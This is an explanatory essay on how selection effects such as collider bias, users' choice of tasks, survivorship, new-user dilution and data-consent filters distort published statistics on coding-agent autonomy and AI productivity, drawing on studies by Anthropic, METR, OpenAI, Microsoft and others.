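Users who are both unskilled and cautious don't turn the mode on, so every unskilled adopter is risk-tolerant, but only half of the skilled adopters are. As a result, skill and risk tolerance have a correlation of −0.5 among adopters, even though they are uncorrelated among all users. Epidemiologists call this collider bias or Berkson's paradox.

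An analyst who can see skill but not risk tolerance will then underestimate the effect of skill. Skilled adopters average 20 minutes and unskilled adopters 15, so skill appears to add 5 minutes when it actually adds 10. If risk tolerance added 20 minutes instead of 10, both groups would average 25 and skill would appear to make no difference. Measuring risk tolerance too would solve the problem here, because among risk-tolerant adopters, skilled people average the correct 10 minutes more than unskilled people.

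The size of the distortion depends on how skill and risk tolerance combine to affect who opts in. Suppose half of skilled people and half of unskilled people are risk-tolerant. Suppose also that 10% of people with neither trait opt in, skill triples that chance and risk tolerance doubles it, so 60% of people with both opt in. Two-thirds of skilled adopters and two-thirds of unskilled adopters are then risk-tolerant, so the traits remain independent among adopters. Nobody has measured how the traits combine for coding agents.

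Anthropic's expertise gradient could contain the same distortion, since its novices had all chosen to use a coding agent. If using an agent in an unfamiliar subject takes some boldness, these novices let it run further than a typical novice would, and the general gap between novices and experts is wider than the reported 5 actions for novices and 12 for experts. The surveys that come closest to measuring risk tolerance are also limited to people who had already opted in to some use of AI. Wu and colleagues recruited only current users of coding agents, and Choudhuri and colleagues dropped the 24 respondents who had no experience with AI.

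## Which tasks people hand over

Task selection is each user's choice of which tasks to give a coding agent in autonomous mode and which to do by hand or supervise step by step. Users would still make this choice if everyone switched on autonomous mode, even though differences between people who opt in and people who don't would no longer affect the average. Task selection biases an average when the agent would behave differently on the tasks people keep back, as in the invented example, where adding those tasks lowered the average from 8 minutes to 6.

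A developer might have two jobs to do. The first is to refactor a thoroughly tested part of a program, which means reorganizing the code without changing its behavior. This involves forty files and would take a person a day. The second is to run a one-line command that changes how a live database stores customers' orders. If the agent makes a mistake in the refactoring, the tests will probably fail and the developer can discard the new version. A mistake in the database could corrupt orders for hours before anyone notices. The developer lets the agent refactor over lunch and runs the database command by hand, so the telemetry includes a long autonomous turn but no record of the database job.

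The covariance formula also applies to tasks if Y is the time the agent would work alone on a task and D is 1 when the user hands the task over. Switching the mode on for a random fifth of accounts would remove the selection of users but not the selection of tasks, because those users would still choose to do some tasks, such as database work, themselves.

### Favorable tasks and easy tasks

The developer handed over the harder job because it was more favorable. A task is favorable if the user is somewhat familiar with the work and can check the result with little effort, undo mistakes and contain the effects. An easy task needs little time or skill. Many tasks are both easy and favorable, but the database command is easy and unfavorable.

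Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and found similar criteria. They tended to delegate work that was easy to verify, self-contained or low-stakes, such as throwaway debugging code, and kept design decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organization. They also delegated simple tasks, mostly when they knew little about the subject. But one engineer said they probably wouldn't use Claude for a task of less than ten minutes, so people still did some of the easiest work themselves.

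Some engineers gave Claude the peripheral work they knew least about, while others preferred to give it familiar work, where they could check the output. Boredom also played a part, since on average people said they would not have enjoyed 44% of the work that Claude helped with. These are self-reports from people who work for an AI company. More than half of them said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, so a statistic on fully autonomous runs would have left out most of what they did.

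How easily a result can be checked may affect the agent's performance as well as the user's willingness to hand over the task. METR (2025) suggested that models may do better on work that a program can score, partly because AI developers train them on such work. That could help explain why a model that completed hour-long benchmark tasks had not sped up software developers on real projects.

Tasks also differ in how much reliability they need. METR (2026) notes that a model that succeeds half the time at a given task length can't simply take over all shorter tasks, because some are worth automating only at success rates above 98%. A developer can give refactoring to an agent that succeeds nine times in ten, because tests can catch the failures, but that success rate would be unacceptable for work on the database.

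Choosing favorable tasks tends to raise the success rate in autonomous sessions. The effect on turn length is harder to predict. An agent that can run tests can keep correcting itself without asking anyone, which makes turns longer, but a self-contained job may finish quickly.

### Human involvement in Anthropic's API data

Anthropic's February study allows a rough test of the distinction. In addition to Claude Code, it examined about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build on its models. Claude rated the complexity of the task behind each call and judged whether a human was involved. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler. If people mostly let agents run alone on easy work, involvement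 should have been lowest on the simplest tasks.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the gap. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to grant more independence. Neither explanation requires people to select which tasks they hand over. The first would produce the gap even if people handed over tasks at random, and the second attributes it to differences between users. The figures are evidence against the idea that people give agents freedom mainly on easy work, but they don't show that people pick favorable work.

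Measurement error may account for part of the gap. Claude sometimes reported human involvement because the text contained something a person had written, such as a message that a program was moderating. Moderating one message is a simple task, so this error could well be more common on simple tasks. In Claude Code, users interrupted more often as tasks grew more complex, and Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People may therefore approve fewer individual actions on complex tasks but still interact with the agent often.

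The evidence on reversibility is more direct. Claude judged that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8% of API actions. This is consistent with people keeping irreversible work away from agents, but there is no matching figure for the work they kept. Counting actions rather than tasks also lowers the percentage. If a customer-service agent looks up 99 records and then sends one email in each task, only 1% of its actions are irreversible, although every task includes one. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, which involves long runs of file edits.

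Anthropic also grouped similar actions and had Claude score them for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Automated system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8 and 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. These examples suggest that people give agents more freedom where mistakes do less harm, but Anthropic chose them from the extremes, and health checks may also score high on autonomy because they are easy. Some groups scored high on both, though Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests.

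### Success on chosen tasks and on assigned tasks

Task selection can also make an agent look more capable than it is. METR's benchmark assigns models a fixed set of software tasks and estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model's success rate is 50%. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) calculated a similar figure from real use. They took a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how long a person would need for each task and whether the attempt succeeded. They then averaged the results for each task in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and fitted a straight line to the averages.

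| Setting | Who chose the tasks | Human feedback during the attempt | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Users | Often, over several messages | About 19 hours |
| Anthropic's API | Customers | None within a record | 3.5 hours |
| METR's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | METR | None | 2 hours |

None of these task lengths measures how long an agent worked alone. The average Claude.ai task would have taken a person an estimated 3.1 hours, but the person and Claude together needed about 15 minutes.

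Appel and colleagues give two explanations for the longer task lengths in real use. First, people choose which tasks to bring, based on whether they think Claude will succeed, how much effort the setup takes and how much time they might save. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the measured success rate will be too high for the full range of tasks. Second, people on Claude.ai can split a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Splitting the work raises success without any selection, but it also means the agent did not complete the long task autonomously.

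The API figure only partly separates the explanations. Each API record is one prompt and one response, so nobody can correct course partway through, and selection may explain more of the gap between 3.5 and 2 hours. However, some records come from the middle of longer sessions, in which a person or a program may already have divided up the work. Task selection and the chance to correct course both differ between the API and Claude.ai, because API customers choose tasks that suit automation, while Claude.ai users choose tasks that benefit from iteration. A cleaner test would assign the same tasks to both settings, so that task selection could not cause any remaining difference.

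The gap between the API and the benchmark is also fragile. Across all API records, the success rate was 49% and the average task would have taken a person 1.7 hours. An ordinary straight-line fit to the individual records would pass through that point. Since success falls with task length, the line would reach 50% at less than 1.7 hours, below METR's 2 hours. The published 3.5 hours is presumably higher because the fit gives rare and common O*NET tasks similar weight. The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation. Appel and colleagues also do not break down their traffic by model, so the comparison with Sonnet 4.5 may not be like for like.

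The hours are out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were making rapid gains that were becoming harder to measure. But better models won't necessarily raise the figure from real use. As Appel and colleagues note, users may respond to a stronger model by giving it harder versions of the same tasks, which would hold the success rate down.

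### Tasks that exist because of the agent

People hand over some tasks that would not otherwise get done. In the survey of Anthropic's staff, respondents estimated that such tasks made up 27% of their Claude-assisted work, including interactive dashboards and small repairs they would normally have put off. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because it takes so little effort with AI.

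METR (2026) illustrates the effect on averages with an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then doubles the speed of pull requests and leaves documents unchanged. If the engineer still divides the day equally, daily output rises to four documents and eight pull requests. The gain is 33% if measured on the old set of tasks, which takes eight hours without AI and six with it, and 50% if measured on the new set, which takes twelve hours without AI and eight with it.

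The same shift can raise an autonomy statistic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent works alone for 5 minutes on a document and 20 minutes on a pull request. The average rises from 12.5 minutes over the old tasks to 15 minutes over the new ones, even though the agent has not become more independent at either kind of work.

In its June study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. A change in average autonomy over those months could come from this shift in tasks, from people giving the agent more freedom within each kind of task, or from both.

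An analyst can hold the mix of categories constant, but people also choose which tasks to hand over within each category. METR makes this objection to productivity estimates that apply the time saved on requests to Claude to every task of the same type. Claude may translate a paragraph five times faster than a person would, but it may save much less time on some of a translator's other documents. Refactoring likewise includes code with thorough tests and code with none, and a developer may hand over only the well-tested code. Weighting refactoring correctly in the average would not remove that bias.

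### The tasks missing from METR's experiment

In METR's experiment on AI speedups, many of the tasks that developers most wanted to give to AI never entered the sample. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data covered 57 open-source developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

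Randomization made the tasks done with and without AI comparable, but only among the tasks developers submitted, and many developers held some back. The estimates are also imprecise.

| Developers | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 who returned from the earlier study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Some selection also happened after randomization. METR found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI group, and one finished none of them. If they dropped the tasks that were slowest without AI, the remaining no-AI times would look too short and the benefit of AI too small. Recorded times were also unreliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

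METR's view that the estimates are too low depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will speed up. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous author TFD (2026) checked this against the submitted tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by an estimated 5% on the rest. This is only weak support for METR's view of the direction of the bias, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose a threshold that gave a large difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty.

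TFD also made a rough guess at the speedup with the missing cases included. If half the tasks and developers were missing and had unusually large gains, the overall speedup would be about 20% instead of the 6% in the full sample. Most of that increase comes from assuming that the missing developers resembled the one with the largest estimated gain. Adjusting only for the missing tasks gives about 10%. Nobody observed those tasks, so METR could not simply apply either number as a correction.

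Transcripts of agent sessions have the opposite gap, because they contain only tasks that people gave to an agent. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The staff appeared to finish these tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. By comparison, an 18% cut in task time makes someone about 1.2 times as fast.

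The people and methods differed, so task selection can't explain the whole discrepancy. The model also tended to overestimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR treats the transcript figures as a soft upper bound on the staff's overall gain, partly because people use AI where they expect it to help. In METR's example, someone who works four times as fast with Claude Code for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall.

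Researchers can prevent participants from selecting tasks by giving everyone the same one. In a November 2026 pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. However, METR chose a task whose result can be checked with a timer, and the speedup could be quite different on work that is harder to verify.

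## Users who leave and users who arrive

In Anthropic's data, auto-approval rises with session count. This could be because people learn to trust the agent, or because cautious users leave. Only users who keep going reach high session counts, so if a product loses its cautious users faster than its confident ones, the curve will rise even if nobody changes a setting.

### How departures alone can double an average

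In an invented example, 1,000 people start using a coding agent. 750 are cautious and auto-approve 10% of their sessions, while 250 are confident and auto-approve 50%. No user's auto-approval rate changes over time. After some months, 8% of the cautious users and 72% of the confident users remain.

| Group | Users at the start | Share who stay | Users who remain | Sessions auto-approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
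| Cautious | 750 | 8% | 60 | 10% |
| Confident | 250 | 72% | 180 | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 24% | 240 | 20% at the start, 40% among those who remain |

Confident people have gone from a quarter of the users to three-quarters, and that alone doubles the average.

Departures have to be very uneven to have this effect. The confident users in the example are nine times as likely to stay as the cautious ones. If they were three times as likely, the average would reach 30%, and if they were twice as likely, 26%. The required gap is smaller when users differ more initially. If 875 people auto-approved 10% of sessions and 125 auto-approved 90%, the starting average would again be 20%, but a ratio of about four would be enough to reach 40%. Smaller monthly differences can also add up to a large gap. Keeping 94% of confident users and 60% of cautious users each month would produce the example's figures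 after five months.

Departures can also lower the average. If the boldest users quit after losing work to an unwatched agent, the remaining users will be more cautious than the original group, and the average could stay flat even as those who stay come to trust the agent more.

The example starts and ends at about the same rates as Anthropic's curve, but users could be missing from the far end of that curve without having quit. Even the earliest sign-ups needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study appeared in February, so a cautious developer still using Claude Code once a day would have had only about 150. The far end must also consist almost entirely of people who signed up in the autumn, because someone who joined on January 1 would have needed almost 16 sessions a day to reach 750.

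### Learning, cohorts and survivorship

A rising curve could have three causes, alone or in combination. One is learning, in which individual users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Another is cohort differences, in which people who signed up earlier differed from later users from the start, perhaps because enthusiasts come first. The third is survivorship, in which users who give the agent less freedom are more likely to leave. Each would produce a different pattern if it were the only cause.

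| Explanation | One user's auto-approval rate over time | Users from different sign-up months, at the same session count | Early sessions of people who later stay or leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Rises | Similar | Similar |
| Cohort differences | Flat | Different | Similar within a sign-up month |
| Survivorship | Flat | Similar | Those who stay auto-approve more from the start |

An analyst could distinguish these patterns by following a fixed group, such as everyone who signed up in October and eventually reached 750 sessions. Let E be the auto-approval rate of that group in its first 50 sessions. If all October sign-ups averaged 20% in their first 50 sessions and the group that reached 750 ended at 40%, the rise splits into two parts:

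40 − 20 = (E − 20) + (40 − E)

The first part, E − 20, comes from which users stayed, and the second comes from changes in those users' behavior. In the invented example E is 40%, so the whole rise comes from departures. If E were 32%, departures would account for 12 points and individual change for 8. Including only users who signed up in the same month keeps cohort differences out of both parts. Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions over time, but its main article gives only the pooled curve, not one for a fixed group of users.

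Even the second part would not reflect learning alone, because models and products also improve while people gain experience. A user's tenure in months is today's date minus the sign-up date, so no dataset can separate the effects of tenure, sign-up date and current date without an additional assumption. Measuring experience in sessions instead of months helps, since two people who joined on the same day may build up sessions at different speeds.

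Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design in *Habituation at the Gate* to study people who review code submitted by AI agents to open-source projects. They took 400 reviewers with at least ten such reviews each and split each person's history at its midpoint, so both halves contain the same people in the same proportions. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later one. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

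Yu and colleagues fitted a model for each reviewer that included both the number of past reviews and the date, to separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with date for 46%. The individual estimates must be noisy, since the median reviewer had only 17 reviews and experience and date rise together. Yu and colleagues also had no direct measure of code quality, so reviewers may have approved more because the agents got better. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, which is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer inline comments on the agents' code. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust does.

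This is reasonable evidence that individuals can become more permissive with experience, although approving a finished code change is different from letting an agent act without prompts. It also provides little information about people who stopped early. The full dataset had 2,494 reviewers, but the 400 would not include someone who rejected three agent submissions and then refused to look at any more.

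Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, also followed the same people over time and found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring more productive staff cannot explain why the same person's output rose, but output does not measure how much freedom someone gives an agent.

Following a fixed group works only if its members stay in the study. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes repeated interviews about AI with museum professionals, whose number fell from 23 in 2023 to 19 in 2026. Both collection researchers withdrew, including one of the strongest opponents of AI. According to the paper, their withdrawal may have contributed to the apparent softening of attitudes.

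Researchers often check for this problem by comparing the backgrounds of people who stayed and people who dropped out. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) made this comparison for a two-wave survey in which 95 of the 158 eligible first-wave engineers (60%) took part in the second wave. The two groups did not differ significantly in gender, experience, role, programming language, company size or country, and the authors concluded that dropout was not systematic. But none of the six variables measures how much someone trusts or uses AI. The second wave also excluded four respondents who did not use coding assistants, some of whom may have stopped using them since the first wave.

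### Success by tenure

Survivorship also complicates the evidence that people get better at using AI. For its March Economic Index report, Anthropic had Claude judge whether conversations on Claude.ai succeeded. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, such as corporate financial analysis and valuation. It rose to about 4 points with further controls for model, type of use and country.

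Differences in task type, model strength and country do not fully explain why long-tenure users did better, since the analysis controls for them. Controlling for task type may even remove some real learning, because part of getting better at using AI is finding out which tasks it does well. But users can still differ within a task category. When asking for a valuation, one person may supply clean accounts and a precise question while another makes a vague request, and that difference could have existed when they signed up.

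Statistical controls cannot make up for users who are missing from the data. Anthropic says it does not observe users who signed up a year earlier and have since stopped. Suppose that, on one task in one country with one model, half of new users succeed 55% of the time and half succeed 75% of the time, for an average of 65%. If 35% of the less successful half and 65% of the more successful half remain after six months, the remaining users will average 68%. This 3-point gap appears without any learning, even though the more successful users are less than twice as likely to stay. Selective departure could therefore produce the whole success gap much more easily than it could double the auto-approval rate.

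Measuring tenure from the sign-up date may also hide some learning. Someone who opened an account a year ago, tried the tool once and came back in February counts as a long-tenure user despite having almost no practice.

Anthropic names survivorship and differences between cohorts as possible explanations. People who stay may have tasks that suit Claude, and early adopters may be more technical. Anthropic found that the schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year for each year since sign-up. Using a chatbot is unlikely to teach people that much, so early adopters were probably more educated, or used Claude for more demanding work, from the start. Comparing long-tenure users' recent conversations with those from their own first month would remove such fixed differences, but an analyst would still have to allow for improvements in Claude over the same period.

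### Who stops using agents

Few studies can observe people who stop using a tool, and the best data come from Microsoft. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied the rollout of Copilot CLI there and counted engineers as retained if they used it on at least 5 of the 14 days beginning with their first use. They then estimated which engineers were more likely to be retained.

Engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week before the rollout had 31% higher odds of staying than those who had created none. The odds were 66% higher for engineers with many recent users among the colleagues who shared their manager's manager than for those with none, and 22% higher for engineers whose own manager used the tool. Earlier use of Copilot in a code editor lowered the odds by 12% to 15%, perhaps because these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to. Job level and years at the company mattered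 little.

People who keep using the tool are therefore not a random sample of those who try it, and they tend to be busier coders. The differences are modest, however. If half of the engineers with no earlier pull requests stayed, 31% higher odds would mean that about 57% of the busiest group stayed. That is a ratio of 1.13, compared with nine in the invented example, though the Microsoft figure covers only two weeks and the gap could widen over months. The definition of retention also depends on how often engineers use the tool, so someone who uses it every Monday for a year would not count as retained. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not report permission settings, so these results don't show whether cautious engineers left sooner.

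Anthropic's June study of Claude Code also provides some evidence on why people might leave. It looked at sessions that had problems, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Among these sessions, 19% of those with novice users were abandoned, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if Claude judged it a failure and it had produced no code.

A novice who abandons a session may still return to the product the next day. Sessions labeled as abandoned may also include failed attempts to understand existing code, where the user never wanted any code written. But if bad sessions drive people away, novices are likely to leave sooner than experts. Experts, whose prompts set off more actions, would then make up a larger share of the remaining users, and the average number of actions per prompt would rise even if no individual's did. Testing this would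 require data on whether the people who abandoned sessions came back.

A study of Cursor shows how much an average can depend on whether it includes people who quit. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It dates adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file in the project. Commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by an estimated 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that.

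He and colleagues offer two explanations. Adopting Cursor made code more complex and increased the number of warnings from automated checks, both of which slow later work. But by their estimates, complexity would have to roughly triple, or warnings increase about fivefold, to cancel the gain, and the actual increases were about 42% and 30%. They therefore think many developers also became frustrated and used Cursor less or gave it up.

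The main estimate by He and colleagues includes developers who stopped using Cursor, because a project stays in the adopting group whether or not anyone there still uses it. When they kept only the months in which someone edited the Cursor configuration files, the projects still showed a gain in output. Cursor's own telemetry would be closer to this second estimate, since it covers only people who are still using the product. The second estimate is probably too favorable, because a saved edit to those files is itself a commit, so the filter removes every month in which a project was idle.

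### New users and diluted averages

New users can hide a real change in behavior, just as departing users can make behavior appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose 1,000 users each raise their auto-approval rate from 20% to 30%, while 1,000 new users join with an auto-approval rate of 10%. The average is still 20%, even though every existing user has given the agent more freedom.

New users may have masked an increase in the freedom that existing users gave Claude Code, whose user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic found that the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and said it would expect this stability in a fast-growing product because newcomers grant less freedom. It also lists the influx as one possible reason the longest turns became shorter after mid-January. But the median would also have stayed stable if neither old nor new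 users had changed how much freedom they granted. Plotting the median separately for each sign-up month would help distinguish these cases.

When growth slows, the effect reverses. If new users always auto-approve 20% of sessions and established users 40%, the average is 30% when half of all sessions come from new users and 35% when a quarter do. A company whose growth was slowing could therefore report increasing autonomy for a while even if users at every level of experience behaved as before.

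An influx of new users could raise or lower an autonomy average. On Claude.ai, newer users hand over tasks with a bare instruction more often than long-standing users do, which could push the average up. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations there grew from 35% to 42% of the total, which Anthropic links partly to casual users signing up. Its measure of how much autonomy people gave Claude rose slightly over the same period. However, new users' effect is hard to isolate because the share of collaborative conversations also rose slightly and coding work was moving to other products.

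Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the gains in the Cursor study may have faded partly because use spread from keen early adopters to less committed users. At Microsoft, engineers who were using Copilot CLI or Claude Code in the week of January 5 merged an estimated 24% more pull requests through the end of April than they would have without the tools. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference well within the margin of error. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also note that the Microsoft engineers had newer tools than the developers in the Cursor study.

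Dilution seems a weak explanation for the Cursor result, though it is a problem for averages over a growing user base. He and colleagues measured time from each project's own adoption date and designed the study to have at least six months of data after it, so late-adopting projects should affect the first month as well as the third. Less engaged developers could still have joined within a project, but the outcome was the project's total commits, so they would have added little to the total without canceling anyone else's gain. The gain also faded in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits, so other contributors could have diluted it only slightly.

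The Cursor data are more consistent with users abandoning the tool and with the tools being older. He et al. point out that open-source volunteers can easily drop a frustrating tool, while employers may keep people using one through mandates and training. The Microsoft estimate for January to April follows a fixed group of engineers, so it includes those who stopped using the tools and isn't diluted by newcomers. But everyone in that group was already using the tools in the first week of the rollout, and colleagues who started in April may not gain as much.

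## Which sessions reach the data

A developer can run long tasks in an autonomous mode for months without contributing to a published figure. Whether a session reaches the data is a separate selection step from the choice of mode. The covariance formula also applies to this step, with D equal to 1 for sessions the analyst can see and 0 for the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose several filters at this step, mostly in footnotes and lists of limitations, but the size of the effect is mostly unknown.

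### Consent to data use

To find out whether people are giving Codex harder tasks, Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each user request. The requests came from a random 0.1% of the individual accounts whose owners allow OpenAI to train on their data. Random sampling makes the sample representative of those accounts, but it can't correct for the exclusion of business accounts and people who refused.

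The direction of the bias is unknown. A contractor working on a client's confidential code has good reason to refuse to share data, and may also give Codex day-long jobs. If many people who refuse do the same, the estimated task lengths are too short. But people who are wary of sharing data may also be wary of agents and keep their tasks small, which would make the estimates too long. OpenAI could get evidence of the direction by comparing consenting and refusing accounts on a measure that doesn't require reading messages, such as daily runtime.

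This problem affects the paper's finding that tasks grew longer between late 2025 and May 2026 less than it affects the task length reported for any one month, since a constant bias would affect both ends of the trend. However, the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so the mix of people who consent may also have changed. Anthropic similarly limited its comparison of harm in auto mode and manual mode to accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis.

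### Work that nobody attends

Anthropic left three kinds of use out of its June study of Claude Code: sessions in other companies' code editors, sessions started through its software development kits, and "headless" runs, in which a user launches a single prompt from the command line. Anthropic says it excluded them because much of this use comes from automated pipelines with no user in conversation, and because it can't see the whole session even when a user is present. The turn lengths, auto-approval rates and interruption rates in the February study also cover interactive use only.

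Excluding scripted sessions can remove the most autonomous work. For example, a developer might write a script that starts Claude Code at two every morning to upgrade software libraries, run the tests and submit the result. Nobody is there to approve an action, answer a question or interrupt. If a published share of unsupervised sessions omits such runs, it is very likely too low for all agent use, though it may be right for sessions with a person at the keyboard.

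Leaving out scripted runs could make the average run length too high or too low. For example, suppose the data covers 1,000 interactive turns that average 2 minutes and excludes 500 scripted runs. If the scripted runs are library upgrades that last 30 minutes each, the average over everything is 11.3 minutes. If they are ten-second jobs that label bug reports, it is 1.4 minutes. In both cases, a third of the runs have no human present. Anthropic calls the excluded use a substantial share of activity but doesn't say how long the runs last.

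OpenAI's runtime figures also leave out non-interactive turns, such as those in a batch script. Johnston and colleagues remove any gap of more than 30 minutes between an agent's responses, because long gaps often mean that the agent is paused or waiting for the user. Without that rule, a night spent waiting for the user to answer a question could count as work. But the rule also removes the time an agent spends waiting for a 45-minute test suite to finish, while a 25-minute wait counts in full. Both exclusions lower the total, and leaving out non-interactive turns probably matters most for people who have automated the most.

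Data restricted to interactive sessions can still include unattended work that looks attended. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that when Claude Code starts further Claude Code sessions, the messages it writes to them may be indistinguishable from those a person typed. An analyst who counts these messages as human prompts will split one long autonomous run into several short turns and underestimate the number of actions per prompt.

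*AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by the vendor Jellyfish Research, analyzes Claude Code telemetry from companies that use Jellyfish's software. The telemetry does not directly record how a session was launched, and Jellyfish did not try to infer it, so scripted runs were not excluded and may be mixed in with interactive ones. The study's 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure for interactive turns in January, but the two are hard to compare because Jellyfish used later data and counted idle time. Some long runs in the sample were unattended but involved few decisions. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another did little except check something every ten minutes.

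### API calls and small groups

Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which of its customers' API requests belong to the same run. An agent that works for three hours may appear as several hundred unconnected tool calls. The February study therefore has no turn lengths for API agents and no measure of their users' experience. Its duration figures come from Claude Code alone, which is used overwhelmingly for software engineering. Code is unusually easy to test, so people may let a coding agent run longer than they would an agent in law or finance. But a customer's fully automated service might run far longer than anything in Claude Code, so it is unclear whether the study's figures overstate or understate how long agents run in general.

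Sampling individual calls gives extra weight to long tasks. Suppose nine tasks take 10 calls each with a person involved, and a tenth takes 110 calls with nobody involved. A person is involved in 90% of the tasks but only 45% of the calls. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop. If longer tasks get less supervision, as the lower rate of human involvement on complex tasks suggests, more than 73% of tasks would have a human in the loop, and counting calls makes agents look more autonomous than counting tasks would.

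Two other blind spots probably make human oversight look rarer than it is in real use. A customer's staff may review an agent's output after the last API call, where Anthropic can't see them. The sample also includes some customers' tests of their agents, which Anthropic can't separate from real use, and an automated test seldom has a person approving steps. The classifier's tendency to detect humans who aren't there has the opposite effect.

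Privacy rules remove rare uses from the data. When Anthropic groups similar API actions and plots their risk and autonomy, it drops any group with too few distinct calls or customers. A single company could run thousands of agents overnight on an unusual task and never appear on the plot. Anthropic describes the region of high risk and high autonomy as sparsely populated, and the rule may be part of the reason, since new and extreme uses tend to start with a few customers. If the dropped groups are small, omitting them would have little effect on an overall average, but it is a more serious problem for someone looking for the most autonomous agents.

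### Public traces and donated sessions

Researchers outside the companies often work from GitHub, the largest public host of software projects, where agents leave configuration files, signed commits and recognizable branch names. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) catalog these traces and explain how much agent activity the traces miss in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. They estimate that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed some trace in mid-October 2025. More than 40% of the projects with traces had none in their commits, so it was hard to tell whether developers used an agent heavily or had only set one up. About 20% of projects with agent configuration or guidance files kept all of those files out of the public record. Developers can also turn off the signature that Claude Code adds to commits by default.

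Counts of adoption from such traces are therefore likely to be too low. The traces offer little evidence about autonomy, because a commit looks the same whether the developer approved every step or none. Some projects publish the file that lists which actions their agent may take without approval. Robbes and colleagues suggest using these files to compare closely supervised projects with others, but this comparison would again cover only the projects that publish them.

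Which attempts become public also depends on the product. Codex users tend to revise the agent's work privately before submitting it, while GitHub's Copilot submits a draft pull request and revises it in public. As of October 20, 2025, projects had merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests and 63.2% of Copilot's, but Copilot's rate was 93.1% with drafts excluded. Much of Codex's apparent lead came from failed attempts that never reached GitHub.

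Complete session records, which show the prompts, tool calls and interruptions missing from GitHub traces, are rarer. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had installed Entire, a free tool that logs agent sessions alongside the code. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed.

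The people who donate such logs are early adopters working in public, so that share may be too high for developers in general. But people who install a tool to track an agent may also supervise it more closely than most. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own code repository, so one company's habits have a lot of weight. Baumann and colleagues also removed data that appeared to come from automated bots, so SWE-chat can miss unattended work, much as the companies' interactive-only figures do.

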